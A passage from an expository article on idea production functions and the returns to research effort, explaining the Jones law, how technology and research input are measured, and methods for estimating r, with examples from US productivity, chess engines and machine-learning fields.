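# Measuring the returns to research: methods, and evidence from chess, machine learning and optimisation algorithms

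## What an idea production function is

An idea production function is an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. Economists first wrote such equations for whole economies, to explain why living standards keep rising. They have since applied them to single technologies such as computer chips, crops, medicines and software.

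Suppose ten programmers maintain a route-planning program, and their changes make it 20% faster each year. Their employer then hires ten more. If the new programmers were as good as the first ten and no work overlapped, the program would get 40% faster each year. But some of the twenty will try the same idea at the same time, so the rate may rise only to 30%. The bigger team also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so even 30% may not last. An idea production function has one number for duplication, which lowers the rate immediately, and another for the exhaustion of easy ideas, which lowers it over years.

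### Productivity, software efficiency and doubling times

For a whole economy, the usual measure of technology is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in its *Technical note*, calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined inputs. Its *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that private nonfarm businesses produced 2.6% more in 2025 than in 2024, using 1.7% more combined capital and labour. TFP rose by 0.8% (subtraction gives 0.9, and rounding presumably explains the gap). This growth is inferred as a remainder, and economists treat it, with reservations, as the effect of better ideas.

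Progress in software is measured more narrowly, by algorithmic progress, which is improvement in a program's methods rather than in the machines that run it. Software efficiency measures this progress as the factor by which a program reduces its use of a resource while reaching the same result. The resource may be running time, data or compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a program. If last year's chess program needed ten seconds to find a move and this year's finds an equally good one in five, software efficiency has doubled. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, uses the term "effective compute" for hardware and software gains taken together. By that measure, doubling software efficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of machines.

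Researchers often report such progress as a doubling time. To turn it into a yearly growth rate, suppose that A, the level of technology, grows at a constant rate g, so that A(t) = A(0) e^(gt). It doubles after T years, when e^(gT) = 2. Taking logarithms,

g = ln 2 / T

where ln 2 is about 0.69. The density of transistors on a chip has doubled roughly every two years, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, convert to about 35% a year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of estimation methods, list a doubling time of nine months for computer vision and about 6.3 years for linear programming. Those come to 92% and 11% a year.

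These rates are continuously compounded, so they are lower than the percentage increase over a full year. A quantity growing at a continuous rate of 35% is 41% higher after twelve months, and one growing at 92% is about two and a half times as high. Economists prefer continuous rates because they simplify the algebra. For example, if one quantity is the square of another, its growth rate is exactly twice as large.

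### The Jones law of motion

The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed the equation that most later work uses. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues, the Jones law of motion is

(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

A is the output measure, such as TFP or software efficiency. On the left, dA/dt is how much A increases per unit of time, and dividing it by A gives a proportional rate, such as 5% a year. I is the research input, such as the number of researchers or their spending adjusted for wages. The constant θ (theta) is the general productivity of research in the field, and its value also depends on the units chosen.

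The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much research effort is duplicated. Doubling the research input multiplies the rate of progress at that moment by 2^λ, which is a doubling if λ = 1 and a rise of 41% if λ = 0.5. The route-planning team, whose rate went from 20% to 30%, has a λ of about 0.58. If λ = 0, research effort has no effect on the rate of progress, and if β is also zero, technology improves at the constant rate θ.

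The exponent β (beta) determines how strongly progress slows as technology advances. If A doubles while the research input stays fixed, the growth rate falls to half its previous value when β = 1, falls to a quarter when β = 2, and stays the same when β = 0. Any β above zero means that ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the customary nicknames "stepping on toes" for duplication and "fishing out" for the growing scarcity of ideas.

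"Harder to find" refers here to percentage gains. Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would be about whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The distinction between percentage and absolute gains matters when β lies between 0 and 1. Many papers write the same law as dA/dt = θ I^λ A^φ, and Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the two forms are identical, with φ = 1 − β. If β and φ are both 0.5, past discoveries help today's researchers add more to A in absolute terms, but not enough to keep the percentage rate from falling. If β is above 1, the absolute gains shrink too.

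### Romer's equation and why Jones changed it

Jones was revising an earlier equation. Paul Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), wrote the output of new designs as

dA/dt = δ H A

where H is the human capital (roughly, education and training) at work in research and δ is a productivity constant. Dividing both sides by A leaves a growth rate of δH. This is the Jones law with β = 0 and λ = 1. A fixed number of equally trained researchers then produces constant exponential growth for ever, and twice as many produce twice the growth rate, also for ever.

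Romer reasoned that an engineer working today is more productive than an equally educated one of a century ago because today's engineer can draw on every design worked out in between. This makes it plausible that A belongs on the right-hand side, but it does not show that research output should rise in exact proportion to A. Romer acknowledged this, writing that "unbounded growth is more like an assumption than a result of the model." He considered it an empirical question whether opportunities for research were petering out, and he saw no evidence of it in recent history.

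The difficulty with Romer's equation is that a rising number of researchers means a rising growth rate (Jones 1998, *Growth*). If researchers increase by 4% a year, their number doubles about every 17 years, so TFP growth that starts at 1% would reach 2% after 17 years, 4% after 35 and 8% after 52. TFP growth did not accelerate like this in the twentieth century. Accelerating growth does fit the much longer record before 1900, which the economist Michael Kremer traced back to one million BC, but Jones notes that this record is also consistent with his own equation.

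Jones addressed this problem in 1995 by letting β exceed zero. Research then gets harder as technology advances, but rising research effort can offset the difficulty and keep growth at a steady rate. Many growth theorists disliked the consequences. A permanent research subsidy raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, and exponential growth can continue only if the research input keeps growing.

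Several economists, including Alwyn Young, tried to keep Romer's conclusions by supposing that a larger economy spreads its researchers over proportionally more products, so that the effort per product, and therefore the growth rate, stays constant. Jones replied that this works only if the number of products grows exactly in step with population. If the number of products grows a little more slowly than population, economic growth accelerates as before; if it grows faster, long-run growth depends on population growth again. This is a strong objection because nothing in these models forces the proportion to be exact, though the real proportion might still be close.

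### The returns to research effort

Suppose now that technology grows at a constant rate g_A and the research input at a constant rate g_I. The left side of the Jones law is then constant, so A^(−β) I^λ must be constant as well. Taking its logarithm and differentiating with respect to time gives

−β g_A + λ g_I = 0

and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The returns to research effort, r, is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. If the number of researchers grows by 6% a year and technology by 3%, r is 0.5.

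When β is above zero and research input grows steadily, a field gradually moves towards this balance. If technology is growing faster than the balanced rate, A^(−β) falls faster than I^λ rises, so growth slows. The reverse happens if technology is growing more slowly than that rate. Until the field reaches balance, the ratio of the observed growth rates of technology and research input need not equal r.

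The long-run answer to the question about the programmers also depends on r. Jones shows that in steady growth A is proportional to the number of researchers raised to the power r = λ/β. Suppose two fields are identical except that one always has twice as many researchers. In the long run, the larger field's technology is 2^r times as advanced as the smaller field's, or 41% more advanced if r = 0.5, but both technologies grow at the same rate.

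### What a doubling of cumulative effort buys

There is another way to read r, which does not require steady growth. Multiplying the Jones law by A^β gives A^(β−1) dA/dt = θ I^λ, and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

If λ = 1, the integral is the total research effort so far, S, measured in researcher-years, for example. Once technology has risen far above its starting level, A(0)^β is small enough to ignore, and A is approximately (βθS)^(1/β). Since r = 1/β when λ = 1, A is roughly proportional to S^r, so each doubling of S multiplies A by about 2^r.

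| r | β, if λ = 1 | Effect on A of doubling cumulative effort | Increase in cumulative effort needed to double A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 times | 4 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times | 1.41 times |

A team of constant size that has worked on a program for ten years will double its cumulative effort over the next ten. In that decade the program becomes 1.41, 2 or 4 times as efficient, depending on whether r is 0.5, 1 or 2. Doubling cumulative effort again takes another twenty years. After t years of constant effort, the annual growth rate is r/t, so even when r is 2 it falls from 20% at year ten to 10% at year twenty. A higher r gives faster growth at every date, but the rate still falls unless research effort grows.

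The power law is a good approximation only after research has raised A well above its starting value, so it is poor for young fields. When r = 1 and A starts at 1, for example, doubling the total effort that raised A to 10 adds another 9 and brings it to 19, close to the 20 that the power law gives. If A has only reached 2, doubling the effort brings it to 3, while the power law gives 4.

The simple form also depends on λ = 1. With duplication, how a field spreads its effort over time matters as well as the total. A hundred people working for one year and ten people working for ten years both put in 100 researcher-years. If λ = 0.5, the smaller team adds about 32 to the integral and the larger team adds 10.

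Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, interprets the returns to AI research in this way, as the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Doubling effort would make AI systems 37% more efficient at the bottom of that range and almost six times as efficient at the top.

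### Other meanings of "returns" and of r

Elsewhere in economics, "returns to R&D" often means a financial rate of return. If a company spends $1 million on research and earns an extra $200,000 a year from it, its private return is 20% a year. If customers and rival firms gain a further $400,000 a year, the social return is 60%. By contrast, r compares percentage growth in technology with percentage growth in effort, and involves no prices or profits. Research across a large economy may therefore have a low r and still pay for itself many times over, because a 1% rise in productivity across the whole economy is worth a great deal. Work on a free chess program may earn its developers nothing even if its r is high.

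The letter r can also cause confusion, because Ord uses it for an exponent on technology. He writes dA/dt = kA^r for a world in which AI does the research with a fixed stock of compute. In the symbols of the Jones law, his r equals 1 + λ − β. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the returns to research effort are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5. Both equal 1 when λ equals β.

### Why the number matters

In the long run, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research effort, so r determines how much technological growth would slow if the number of researchers grew more slowly. In AI, r also matters because AI systems may come to supply the research effort themselves. Better software would then increase research effort, and Epoch AI explains that, in the simplest model, progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below one.

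Economists and AI researchers have data to estimate r in seven cases: US productivity, the chess engine Stockfish, computer vision (programs that interpret images), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), SAT solvers (programs that look for values that make a logical formula true), linear programming (finding the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints), and language models. The data varies greatly in quality from case to case.

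## How ideas and research effort are measured

To estimate r, an economist needs one data series for the level of technology and another for research effort. Both are hard to obtain, because nobody can count ideas directly. The transistor and a better bottle cap are both ideas, but the transistor is far more important. Ideas also overlap, so it is unclear how much the total grows when two laboratories independently find the same improvement, or when a third combines two older methods. There is also no natural unit, so one engineer may describe a new engine as a single invention and another as two hundred small ones.

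Economists infer the quantity of ideas from their effects. Bloom and colleagues treat ideas as percentage improvements in A, so they measure research output by the growth rate of A. This avoids counting individual ideas, but any error in measuring A also causes an error in the estimate of r.

### Patents

Patents are the closest thing to a countable idea, because patent offices record each one's date, owner and field. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched US patents to the census records of private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. Within a firm, 1% more research spending was associated with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016.

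A simple count of patents gives a trivial patent the same weight as a major one, and firms choose what to patent. Patent applications have grown while TFP growth has slowed, and Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, suggest that firms have become more willing to patent their inventions. The average patent may therefore be worth less. Fort and colleagues address this by counting citations from other firms and "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones. Both measures also rose per research dollar. Adjusting patent counts cannot capture ideas that firms keep secret or give away, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas may matter more for growth and may be getting scarcer.

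Patent counts also rise without any change in research when a court widens what inventors can patent or examiners become more lenient. Fort and colleagues allow for this by giving each five-year period its own baseline, which absorbs changes common to all firms. The baselines would also absorb a real decline common to all firms, so the researchers examine them separately and find a statistically significant fall in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

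Some researchers instead use patents to measure research input. Erdil and colleagues warn that this can make λ look very low if a legal change sharply increases patenting without affecting technology.

Even with perfect patent data, the trend in research productivity depends on whether output means new patents or percentage growth in the stock of patents. Growiec and colleagues calculate both for the United States from 1968 to 2019:

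| Measure of research output | Annual change per researcher | Annual change per unit of wage-adjusted spending |
|---|---|---|
| New patent applications | +1.09% | +0.74% |
| New applications relative to patents in force | −1.29% | −1.63% |

Patent applications grew by 3.2% a year, patents in force by 2.4% and the number of researchers by 2.1%. Each researcher filed more applications over time but added a smaller percentage to the existing stock of patents. The Jones law has percentage growth on its left-hand side, so the bottom row is the relevant one. The two rows are compatible if β lies between 0 and 1. Much of the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find comes from whether research output is defined as the number of new ideas or as percentage growth in the stock.

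### Total factor productivity

TFP reflects ideas that nobody patents, but because it is a remainder, it also picks up every error in the measurement of output, capital and labour. Its growth rate is

g_TFP = g_Y − (1 − s) g_K − s g_L

where g_Y, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of output, capital and labour, and s is the weight on labour. Suppose these rates are 3%, 4% and 1%. With s = 0.7, TFP grows by 1.1% a year, and with s = 0.6 it grows by 0.8%. The lower weight reduces a growth-ratio estimate of r by 27%, although nothing about the economy or its research has changed.

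Economists usually set s equal to the share of national income that goes to wages. Erdil and colleagues explain that this can mislead if the figures miss some forms of pay, if firms have market power, or if the model leaves out land and natural resources. Estimated TFP growth also depends on how economists treat education. In the example with s = 0.7, if better schooling makes each hour of work 0.5% more productive every year, counting this as growth in labour lowers TFP growth from 1.1% to 0.75%.

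For some countries, output itself is in dispute. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of China's annual TFP growth between 1978 and 2004. The estimate based on official output data is 3.6%. The other, which uses a higher figure for output in 1978, is about zero.

Even if TFP were measured perfectly, it would reflect more than ideas. If workers and machines move from badly run firms to well-run ones, TFP rises without any invention. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that about half of US TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 came from a shift of sales towards firms with high profit margins. If research had no part in that shift, an r based on TFP is about twice as high as it should be for those years. TFP also falls in some recessions because factories stand idle, even though no knowledge has been lost.

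Results for firms need not match results for the whole economy. *The Rising Returns to R&D*, which uses US Census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, finds that firms' TFP became much more responsive to their own research while aggregate productivity growth stagnated. It also finds that research goes out of date faster than before and that technological rivalry has increased. When a firm overtakes a competitor, part of its productivity gain may come at the competitor's expense.

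### Software efficiency

For software, researchers can measure technology more directly, in two main ways. One is to fix a target and track the resources needed to reach it. If a 2015 program needed 1,000 hours of computing to classify images with 90% accuracy and a 2020 program needs 50, efficiency has risen by a factor of 20. The calculation needs no statistical model, but the result applies only to that target. It leaves out progress on tasks that no early program could do, and developers may have tuned their programs to a well-known test.

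The other way is to fit a statistical model that predicts performance from resources. In a simple version, a program's error rate is

E = k (A C)^(−a)

where C is the compute used, A is software efficiency, and k and a are constants that the researcher estimates from many programs. Comparing an old program with a new one gives

A_new / A_old = (E_old / E_new)^(1/a) × (C_old / C_new)

Suppose the error rate halves while compute quadruples. If a = 0.25, halving the error with unchanged software takes 16 times the compute. Compute grew by a factor of 4, so software accounts for the remaining factor of 4. This approach can use every published result, including those from programs that no one tested at the same target. However, the answer depends heavily on the constants. With a = 0.3, the software gain is 2.5 instead of 4. Erdil and colleagues consider neither approach fully satisfactory, but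 they consider either better than having no measure.

Both approaches reduce software progress to a single multiplier, which hides how the gain varies with problem size. Suppose an old method takes n² steps to process n items and a new one takes n log₂ n. The new method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million, so anyone who wants a single value of A has to choose a typical problem size.

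Progress is also hard to summarise when gains differ between tasks. Suppose two problems each take 100 seconds, and a new program solves one twice as fast and the other 32 times as fast. The geometric mean of the gains is 8, but total running time falls only from 200 seconds to about 53, a factor of 3.8. The geometric mean weights each problem's proportional gain equally, whereas total time depends mostly on the problem that remains slow.

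### Choosing a scale for A

Suppose a researcher has a reliable performance series X. The Jones law does not specify whether A should be X, its logarithm or its exponential, and the choice can change r beyond recognition. Take a series that rises from 10 to 100 in one decade and from 100 to 1,000 in the next, while research input doubles each decade. The growth-ratio method gives:

| Choice of A | r, first decade | r, second decade |
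|---|---|---|
| X | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| log X | 1 | 0.58 |
| exp X | 130 | 1,300 |

Only the top row is stable. The other two rows also depend on the units of X. If a change of units turns the series into 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the values for log X become 0.58 and 0.42, but those for X stay the same.

Erdil and colleagues propose a rule for choosing the scale of A. The Jones law implies that exponential growth in research input eventually produces exponential growth in A, so A should be measured on a scale where this seems likely to hold. In the example, that scale is X. A chess rating, by contrast, rises by a roughly fixed number of points each time a program's speed doubles. It therefore behaves like a logarithm, and the researcher has to exponentiate it to recover efficiency. The rule is sensible, but it assumes the form of the law, so data scaled this way cannot be good evidence that the form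 is right.

### Headcount, spending, authors and tests

The simplest measure of research effort is the number of researchers. National statistics usually express it in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one. These counts tend to miss technical work in small firms and on the factory floor.

Research spending covers more than a count of researchers does, including equipment and support staff, but some of its growth reflects rising wages. If spending grows by 8% a year and researchers' pay by 5%, the real input grows by about 3%. Bloom and colleagues divide US investment in intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, and call the result the "effective" number of researchers. The investment figure is mostly research and development, but it also includes the cost of making music, books and films.

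Dividing spending by wages does not fully solve the problem in a large field. Extra money may raise the pay of a few specialists much faster than the pay of graduates in general, so doubling spending may buy far less than twice the research. The choice between headcount and wage-adjusted spending can matter even within one country. In the US data of Growiec and colleagues, wage-adjusted spending grew by 2.45% a year and the number of researchers by 2.1%, a difference that compounds to about 20% over 50 years.

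Few software fields have statistics of either kind. For four software fields, Erdil and colleagues count the unique authors of papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications that labels papers by subject. They use the labels "reinforcement learning", "boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming", and for computer vision they require both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Their published results imply that the number of authors grew by about 64% a year in computer vision, 46% in reinforcement learning, 8% in SAT solving and 7% in linear programming.

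An author count measures research effort only roughly. It gives a student with one paper the same weight as a professor who works on nothing else, and it omits engineers at software companies who never publish. Many papers labelled "linear programming" presumably apply existing solvers to farms or factories without improving the solvers. In computer vision, part of the growth in the count must come from people who were already in the field and switched to deep learning.

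Counting papers instead of authors would give more weight to people who publish often, but it would also count a change in publishing habits as a change in effort. Papers are also partly an output of research, which makes them an awkward measure of its input. For a project that tests every proposed change, as the chess engine Stockfish does, the number of tests is a more direct measure of effort, though it may rise simply because the project has more computers.

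### Narrow and broad inputs

Whatever the unit, someone has to decide whose effort counts. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who write the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose a program's efficiency grows by 50% a year, the number of people on the leading projects also grows by 50%, and the number in the wider field grows by 20%. The growth-ratio method gives

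narrow input: r = 50 / 50 = 1

broad input: r = 50 / 20 = 2.5

Both estimates are based on the same progress, but they lead to different forecasts. If research effort later grows at a steady 10% a year on either measure, the narrow estimate implies long-run progress of 10% a year and the broad one implies 25%. For software that improves itself, the narrow estimate is exactly at the threshold above which progress accelerates, and the broad one is far above it.

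The gap is largest in young fields, because a small group can grow very fast from a low base. This gap cannot last, since the leading projects would eventually outgrow the field that contains them. If they start with 10 people and the wider field with 1,000, this would happen within 21 years at these rates. A narrow measure therefore tends to give a lower r in a field's early years than it would later, if progress continues at the same pace.

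Spillovers are the main reason to prefer a broad input. A vision researcher may borrow a training method from people who work on language. If the input leaves those people out, their contribution is counted in r, which makes r too high when outside research grows faster than research inside the field. The true input may also be a mixture of narrow and broad effort. If the two matter equally and combine as N^0.5 B^0.5, the combined input in the example grows by 35% a year and r is 1.43.

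It is uncertain how much weight a measure of research effort should give to outside research. *What do we know about R&D spillovers and productivity?*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many earlier studies), finds that the average spillover from outside research is positive but smaller than most reviews report, and usually smaller than the effect of an organisation's own research. The spillover is large, however, among firms, industries and countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These economies do most of the world's research, so measures of their research effort that exclude outside research are hard to defend.

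Sometimes the difficulty rules out an estimate altogether. The economist William Nordhaus compiled a long series on the price of a given amount of light, which has fallen over time. It is an excellent output measure because it follows something people want through complete changes of technology. Bloom and colleagues wanted to use it but had to drop it. They explain, in a passage quoted by Erdil and colleagues, that cheaper light came from work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and "We simply did not know how to construct a research series". Counting only lamp designers would leave out the work on generators, while counting all electrical engineers would include much work unrelated to light.

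Erdil and colleagues find that the data often cannot settle which input to use. In principle, a researcher could try several and keep the one that best predicts progress. But a usable input should at least predict better than λ = 0, the assumption that research effort has no effect, and often none of the available inputs does. Alexey Guzey and colleagues make the related criticism that Bloom and colleagues' findings change under other reasonable choices of input.

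### Are new researchers as good as the old ones?

All these measures treat an additional researcher as equal to the average existing one. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that this is wrong for the United States. The share of the workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s, and if the most able people were already researchers, the newcomers were less able on average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

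Ability is inferred from earnings. Researchers who leave for other graduate jobs earn less than those who stay, which suggests that those on the margin of the profession are less able than the average researcher. Graduates who move into research earn more than the non-researchers they leave behind. Earnings also became more unequal among graduates as college attendance grew, which fits a model in which colleges admitted more people of lower ability. Most of the estimated decline in researchers' average ability comes from this expansion of college education. Research has taken a falling share of graduates, which slightly raised researchers' average ability.

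A 49% fall in average ability over 57 years is about 1.2% a year. If the headcount grows by 4% a year, ability-adjusted effort grows by only 2.8%. With technology growing at 1%, r rises from 0.25 to 0.36. The correction matters for forecasts because the decline is temporary. Once the share of workers in research stops rising, it no longer pulls down average ability. Ekerdt and Wu find that allowing for this makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high in the usual growth models.

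Earnings are an indirect measure of research ability, and the figure for 1960 comes from a model because the survey that tracks individual careers covers only recent decades. Other evidence also suggests that researchers' average ability has fallen. In a supplement to a later version of the paper, Ekerdt and Wu (2026) compare inventors by the decade of their first patent. Those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after allowing for the year of the patent. Scores on a standard aptitude test also fell between two generations of scientists and engineers, but not among other workers. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent result could have another explanation. If inventors now have more to learn before they can contribute, even equally able newcomers will achieve less in their early years.

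Dividing spending by wages corrects only partly, at best, for differences in researchers' ability, even though less able researchers earn less. Ekerdt and Wu find that their own headcount and the wage-adjusted series of Bloom and colleagues have grown similarly since 1960.

### Equipment as a research input

A headcount of researchers omits the laboratories, instruments and computers they need. Growiec and colleagues estimated the stock of US research capital by adding each year's investment to the previous year's stock, less 15% for wear. From 1968 to 2019 this stock grew by 3.4% a year, much faster than the number of researchers.

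The paper then estimates how easily capital and researchers can replace each other, and finds an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. When researchers become 10% more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories therefore use only about 7 to 8% more equipment per researcher. With an elasticity below one, neither input can fully make up for a shortage of the other, and hiring more researchers eventually achieves little without more equipment. The paper concludes that the United States has been short of research capital and that ideas have not become harder to find.

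The evidence for substitution is more convincing than that conclusion. Adding an input that grows faster than headcount normally makes research productivity look worse, because more effort has gone into the same result. If capital had a weight of 0.3, total input would have grown by about 2.5% a year instead of 2.1%. The paper's main estimates measure output by new patent applications, which grew faster than either figure, at 3.2% a year. Relative to patents in force, they grew by only 0.8%. The conclusion therefore probably depends largely on the choice of output, although the paper reports broadly similar results with breakthrough patents and with an adjusted TFP series.

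For software, the most important equipment is computers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) studied 151 computer-vision models from 2012 to 2021 and estimated that research with deep learning is about five times as capital-intensive as US science and engineering research in general. Counting authors in such a field leaves out the compute they use for experiments.

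### Estimates from patents and from meta-analyses

Erdil and colleagues list a 2000 study by Michael Porter and Scott Stern among the works that use patents as output and full-time researchers as input. The study covered 16 OECD countries over about twenty years. It measured each country's output in a given year by the number of US patents its organisations received three years later. This count leaves out many minor inventions because a US patent is expensive for a foreign applicant. Porter and Stern regressed the logarithm of the count on the logarithms of the number of researchers and the country's accumulated stock of US patents, with separate baselines for each country and year.

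The coefficient on researchers, which corresponds to λ, was 0.48, so twice as many researchers produced about 39% more patents. The coefficient on the stock, which corresponds to φ = 1 − β, was 1.19. Taken literally, this makes β about −0.19, which would mean that ideas get easier to find as a country accumulates them. This is slightly more optimistic than Romer's assumption of β = 0.

The result changes when the regression includes other countries' patents. The coefficient on a country's own stock is still about 0.9 or more, but the coefficient on the rest of the world's stock is below −1. Porter and Stern attribute this to the requirement that a patented invention be new to the world, which becomes harder to meet as other countries invent more. If every country's stock doubled at once, the two effects would at least largely cancel. For the countries as a group, β would then be about 1 or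 higher, and ideas would be getting harder to find.

The high figure for a single country may also be a statistical artefact. A patent stock is the sum of past patents, so when patenting grows steadily, each year's patents are a constant fraction of the stock. A regression can then give a coefficient near 1 even if old ideas don't help find new ones. The separate baselines remove trends that all countries share, but not a gradual change in one country's habit of filing in the United States. Porter and Stern also found that doubling the patent stock raised TFP by only about 10%, so an r for patents would differ greatly from an r for productivity.

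The meta-analysis *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) finds that the average estimate of φ is slightly below 1. The estimate is lower when existing knowledge is measured by something other than the patent stock, as expected if patent stocks inflate it. In an earlier version, Neves and Sequeira (2017) reported a confidence interval that extended above 1, so their data did not exclude Romer's case.

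*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) finds an average λ of only about 0.2, and some evidence that journals favour certain results. At that value, doubling research effort speeds up progress by 15%. Poor measurement may partly explain the low average, because random error in an input pulls its estimated effect towards zero. Estimates are higher in studies that measure research by labour and in studies that use instrumental variables, which can correct for such error.

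Combining the two averages does little to narrow down r, which equals λ/(1 − φ). With λ = 0.2, r is 1 if φ is 0.8, 2 if φ is 0.9 and 4 if φ is 0.95. As φ approaches 1, r grows without limit.

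## How the returns to research are estimated

Once a researcher has one series for A and another for I, they must find the values of β, λ and θ that link them. Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to do this, all of which use the exact solution of the Jones law. The growth-ratio method and Bayesian estimation can work with a single average growth rate for the technology, while log-linear regression and maximum likelihood usually need dozens of observations.

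### The exact solution

For any two dates t₁ and t₂, the integrated form of the Jones law is

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = βθ ∫ I^λ dt

The integral accumulates research effort, so it grows faster in years with more researchers. A^β rises by the same amount for each unit increase in the integral.

The equation has three unknowns, β, λ and θ. Each period between two measurements of A gives one equation, so solving for the three unknowns requires at least three periods, or four measurements of A. Real series also contain random noise, and its size is a fourth unknown that requires a fourth period.

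Dividing the equations for two periods that share a starting date t₀ removes θ:

[(A(t₂)/A(t₀))^β − 1] / [(A(t₁)/A(t₀))^β − 1] = S(t₂) / S(t₁)

where S(t) is the integral of I^λ from t₀ to t. Suppose a team of constant size maintains a program whose efficiency is 1 at the start, 1.73 after 20 years and 2.24 after 40. Effort has accumulated for twice as long by year 40 as by year 20, so the right-hand side is 2. The left-hand side is 1.69 if β = 1, 2 if β = 2 and 2.43 if β = 3, so β must be 2. But these figures contain no information about λ, because the team never changed size. If λ is 1, r is 0.5, and if λ is 0.5, r is 0.25.

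### The growth-ratio method

The simplest method applies the steady-growth formula, r = g_A / g_I, to growth rates averaged over the whole period. It needs only the first and last values of each series and is exact if growth was steady.

The method can fail completely when growth isn't steady. In the earlier example of a constant team, with λ = 1 and β = 2, the program keeps improving while input growth is zero, so the ratio is infinite even though r is 0.5. The table shows this program and three others over their first 20 years. All four have the same λ and β and initially improve by 5% a year, but their teams grow at different rates.

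| Annual growth of research input | Average annual growth of A | Growth-ratio estimate of r |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | infinite |
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 8.3% | 0.42 |

Only the team that grows by 10% a year is in balance from the start. With slower growth, most of the progress comes from easy ideas that were available at the beginning. Using the ratio means attributing this progress to the few researchers who joined later, which makes the estimate too high. With faster growth, the technology has not yet caught up with the increase in effort, so the estimate is too low.

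The exact solution also shows how long an imbalance lasts. If the input grows at a constant rate g_I, A^β is the sum of a constant and a term that grows at the rate λg_I. Growth becomes steady once the growing term is much larger than the constant. With λ = 1, the growing term doubles every 7 years in the team that grows by 10% a year and every 69 years in the team that grows by 1%. A smaller λ means a longer wait for steady growth. This fits Erdil and colleagues' finding that the method works well when the input rises continuously and λ is large, and can mislead when λ is small.

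Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, apply the method to language models, for which they have only an average rate of software progress. So they have to assume that progress was constant, though they concede that reasoning models may have sped it up.

A researcher who assumes a value for λ can instead solve the exact equation for β. Bloom and colleagues use a similar shortcut, in which they set λ = 1 and divide the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which technology grows. For computer chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while transistor density grew by 35%, which makes β about 0.2 and r about 5.

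Strictly, the shortcut requires growth rates at two instants, which are too noisy to measure, so Bloom and colleagues use averages over decades for the whole economy. The resulting error depends on how much growth differs between the first and last decades. If log A rises by 0.2 in the first decade, by 0.1 in the last, and by 1 between the starts of the two decades, the shortcut gives a β about 5% too low. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the error in the US case is only a few per cent, but they advise against the shortcut because solving the exact equation avoids the error.

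### Log-linear regression

With many observations, a researcher can estimate β and λ separately by linear regression. Taking logarithms of the Jones law turns its exponents into ordinary coefficients:

log[ log(A(t₂)/A(t₁)) / (t₂ − t₁) ] ≈ log θ − β log A(t₁) + λ log Ī + ε

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the growth rate between two measurements, Ī is the average research input in that period, and ε is a random error. Any statistics package can fit this equation, so Erdil and colleagues recommend it as a first pass and as a check on more complicated methods.

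The equation is an approximation that works best over short periods. If β = 2 and A grows by 5% in a period, the left-hand side is about 5% too low before taking the outer logarithm, and if A doubles, it is too low by more than a factor of two. When growth is similar in every period, this error is nearly constant and mostly affects the estimate of θ, which matters little. The research input must also vary little within each period, unless λ is 1, in which case only its average matters.

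A more serious limitation is that A must rise in every period. The logarithm of its growth rate is minus infinity if A stays the same and undefined if A falls. US TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so the regression cannot use the yearly data as they stand. Dropping the years without growth would remove the periods in which research achieved least. Merging years until every period shows growth keeps those years but conflicts with the need for short periods.

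Periods of very slow growth can also distort the estimate. The natural logarithms of 2%, 1% and 0.01% are −3.9, −4.6 and −9.2, so a year of 0.01% growth lies far from the others and can dominate the fit, even though the difference between 0.01% and 1% may be just measurement error.

### Why smooth trends hide β and λ

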